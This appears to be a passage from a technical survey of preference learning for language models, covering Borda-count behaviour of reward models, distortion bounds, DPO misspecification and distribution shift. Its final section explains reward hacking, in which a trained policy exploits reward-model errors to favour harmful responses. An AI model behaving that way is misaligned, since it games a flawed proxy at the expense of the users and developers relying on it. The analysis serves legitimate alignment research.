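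For Whitfill and Slocum, even a single developer with perfectly coherent preferences needs to know how strong those preferences are. A response without a spelling mistake and one without dangerous medical advice may each win nearly every comparison, but a developer who can make only one of these improvements needs to know which matters more. Money is a doubtful measure of utility across a varied population, since the students who most need a Pell Grant can pay the least. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which should remove part of this bias.

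Shirali and colleagues found another way to add information. Suppose a representative of every user type labels each pair, and let $d_u$ be the utility difference for type $u$. If each follows the Bradley-Terry formula, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y)}{P(\text{all prefer } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u d_u\Big),$$

so the unanimous comparisons reveal the sum of the differences. A logistic loss on those comparisons alone is consistent for average utility. It is also wasteful. With ten types who are all nearly indifferent, only about one pair in 512 gets a unanimous label. In the noise-free example, the two groups never agree, so there is nothing to learn from. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly has to discard the pairs on which types disagree, provided that it depends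 on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference.

They tested this loss on an eight-billion-parameter language model with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO. However, they redrew the three labels for each pair until all agreed, and the comparison does not count the discarded labels.

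### Three responses and the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when annotators disagree, reward learning ranks alternatives by Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, uniformly drawn pairs and a reward function that can take any values. They add a small penalty on the size of the rewards so that the training loss always has a minimum.

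Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case without a penalty. At a minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn response. The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side increases with $r(y)$ and otherwise depends on $y$ in no way, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

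Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Each pair of responses appears equally often in the data.

| Response | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 per cent | 0 |
| B | 70 per cent | 0.31 |
| C | 20 per cent | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to both alternatives. Scoring A level with B adds about 0.005 to the average loss per comparison, so every near-optimal reward ranks B above A, which is wrong for anyone who wants to follow majorities. This is a Bayes inconsistency of the pairwise kind found in ranking. It comes from the loss, because the comparisons do show which response each majority prefers. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the choices on a pair with the majority's choice before they fit the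 reward. The fitted reward then orders responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which puts A first. This requires several labels for each pair, but Whitfill and Slocum observe that preference data sets typically have one.

The reward model can also rank options differently from the majority even when the majority preferences match the order of average utilities. Suppose the larger group's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The average utilities are 0.6, 0.14 and 0.04, in the same order as the majority preferences, but the reward model still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

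The result also depends on which responses the developers sample. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A has the higher Borda count, so the reward model's choice changes even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. By changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons, they could change the Borda ranking on 306 of the questions and the top answer on 136.

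Some people defend Borda because it favours compromise. In the example, 40 per cent of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic objection that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate it with summaries of different lengths, where the medium-length one wins despite having the lowest average utility. But it wins only 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Scoring the summaries equally would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001, a difference that few training runs would detect.

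Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied disagreement between sets of labelling instructions, using a public data set in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models were tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each with a safe and a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher on 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness on 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both on 25.1 per cent. The rate was 13.4 per cent for a model that predicted a distribution of rewards, when responses were compared by a very low quantile of that distribution instead of the mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model trained on both. Using the quantile replaces average utility with a more cautious objective, but does not recover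 the strengths of preference missing from the comparisons.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, so a larger $\beta$ means more predictable choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces from unlimited comparisons.

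In the two-group example, suppose the larger group has utilities 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and the smaller group has 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.4 for B. When $\beta$ is above about 16, A wins most comparisons, but a policy that always gives B has 6.7 times the average utility of one that always gives A.

If each user answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

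$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one response highly and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They choose the size of the minority so that every response wins half its comparisons. This part of the loss occurs because the comparisons contain no information about which response is valuable.

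RLHF can do worse than $D(\beta)$, but without a limit on the policy its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches $D(\beta)$ exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, judged by how often people prefer its responses. It therefore wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues also show that for any two policies with average utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$, the probability that the response from policy 1 wins is at most

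$$\frac12 + \beta\Big(\frac{U_1}{4} - \ell\,U_2\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-1/2}{\beta}.$$

When policy 1 is the Nash policy and policy 2 is the best policy, this probability is at least one half, so $U_2/U_1 \le 1/(4\ell) = D(\beta)$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 1 unit | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 per cent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3 per cent | 2.53 | 6.42 |
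| 20 | almost 100 per cent | 10 | 100 |

When choices are noisy, RLHF is nearly as good as any method could be, but the guarantees weaken as choices become more predictable. A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the two-group example does not change any choices, but it reduces the factor from 6.7 to 1.3. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes.

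### Rewards and policies from a limited class

Some published failures of preference training arise because the reward or the policy comes from too small a class. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study rewards that are linear in known features of a response in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They prove that a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, violates two standard requirements for voting rules. The first, Pareto optimality, requires the reward to rank one response above another if every annotator does. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the reward to reproduce the majority's order on all pairs when some linear reward can.

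Suppose the features are length and flattery. All annotators dislike flattery, and each unit of it lowers their utility by half a unit. Each unit of length raises utility by one unit for 60 per cent of annotators and lowers it by one unit for the others.

| Response | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.01 |

Ge and colleagues start their proof from the responses P, Q and R. A fourth response, S, is then added, and all annotators prefer R to S. But a linear reward fitted to equally many noise-free comparisons of each pair has weights of about 0.22 on length and 0.07 on flattery, so it ranks S above R. On every pair where opinion splits 60 to 40, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.405. If the reward used only length, P's lead over R would be twice Q's lead over R. A positive weight on flattery brings these leads closer together,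 which reduces the loss by more than the tiny amount added by ranking R and S the wrong way round.

An unrestricted reward would follow the Borda count and rank R above S, so Pareto optimality fails here because of misspecification: the class of linear rewards does not contain the function needed. Majority consistency fails even with unrestricted rewards, as the example with 60 and 40 per cent showed, so that failure is a Bayes inconsistency for that objective. Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule for linear rewards that meets both requirements. Their model treats the features as fixed, but developers usually train a reward model's features along with its final layer, so the class is larger in practice.

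DPO has a similar weakness even if all annotators share one reward function and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Its reward is $\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so restricting the class of policies also restricts the rewards it can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Initially $\theta = 0$, so the average reward is 2.

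Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1. With $\lambda = 10$, DPO fits this difference by setting $\theta = 0.1$, which also makes the best response less likely. The average reward falls to 1.97. Maximising the true reward with the same penalty gives $\theta \approx -0.05$ and an average of 2.02. If all pairs are equally common, DPO gives $\theta \approx -0.04$, close to the optimum. It moves in the wrong direction only when the pair with rewards 2 and 1 is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others.

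This is misspecification, because an unrestricted policy would recover the true reward from any mix that covers all three pairs. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can represent more rewards.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) make a stronger claim about DPO and related methods. They consider classes of models in which, for any $\varepsilon$, there is a pair of responses whose scores no model can separate by more than $\varepsilon$. On such a pair, equal scores are nearly optimal for the surrogate but can count as a full ranking error, so no useful link function can hold for all distributions. They conclude that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. That cannot happen with the logistic loss, because dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives an upper bound on the zero-one loss.

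The case in the theorem resembles that of the weighted hinge loss that is consistent but has no uniform rate. On any one of these pairs, models that come close enough to the lowest surrogate risk in the class still rank the responses correctly. The theorem's assumption is also questionable for language models. Mohri and Zhong say elsewhere that such models can scale up their scores without limit. If so, a model that separates a pair at all could separate it by more than any $\varepsilon$. The result concerns limited classes and does not show Bayes inconsistency.

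The model of how people choose can also be wrong. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compare two stretches of behaviour and may judge them by the reward collected or by the quality of the decisions. Minimising a loss that assumes one criterion can produce the wrong reward function when people use the other, however many comparisons they make.

### When the policy leaves the data behind

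The trained policy produces a different distribution of responses from the one the comparisons come from. Gölz and colleagues show that this difference can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially in $\beta$.

Their construction has three responses, A, B and C. Suppose, for example, that $\beta = 10$ and almost all users have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, but 3 users in 10,000 have utilities of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Response C appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as A or B, so nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against C. A wins about 27 of every 100,000 comparisons with C, and B wins about 35. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, although its average utility is 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for A.

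The mistake would not matter if RLHF could freely move probability to C. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and C with a vanishingly small probability. The limit on KL divergence then prevents RLHF from moving much probability to C, and it moves almost all the probability to B. The resulting policy's average utility is about 300 times lower than if it always gave A.

This failure combines model misspecification with distribution shift. The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified because no single set of rewards fits all three win rates, and the distribution shifts because the comparison that the policy depends on has almost no weight in the data. Since the reward is unrestricted and the data are unlimited, the whole procedure is also formally Bayes inconsistent for average utility. Nash learning's guarantee of $D(\beta)$ still holds here, so the comparisons contain enough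 information for a much better policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

A distribution shift can also do great damage when all annotators agree and the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. One in 1,000 responses from the reference policy belongs to a rare kind with a true reward of −5, but the reward model scores it 10. The mean absolute error is only 0.015. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy produces the rare kind 96 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is −4.8.

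In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that, for any fixed expected error in the reward model, some data distributions allow high regret, meaning a policy far worse than the best one. They found similar problems when policies are trained with a penalty on distance from a reference policy. On a given distribution, however, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret.

The example with the rare response shows reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, rather than Bayes inconsistency. The reward model's surrogate excess is about 0.02, and further training on the same distribution would correct the error because the rare kind does appear in the comparisons. In the two-group example, a model must have a surrogate excess of about 0.02 to give the right answer, and further training moves it away from that answer. If the rare kind never appeared in the comparisons, more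 data from the same source would not help either, but the failure would then be due to poor coverage.

Reward hacking can also result from a small sample, a limited reward model or annotators who reward the wrong thing. To narrow down the cause, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's current responses and refit the reward model. If the error disappears, it came from poor coverage or too little data. If it remains in a large reward model with plenty of new comparisons, an inconsistent loss and missing information become plausible explanations. Repeating this cycle is risky because the policy then influences the data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses how this feedback can cause alignment to collapse, including when the reward model learns from pairwise comparisons.
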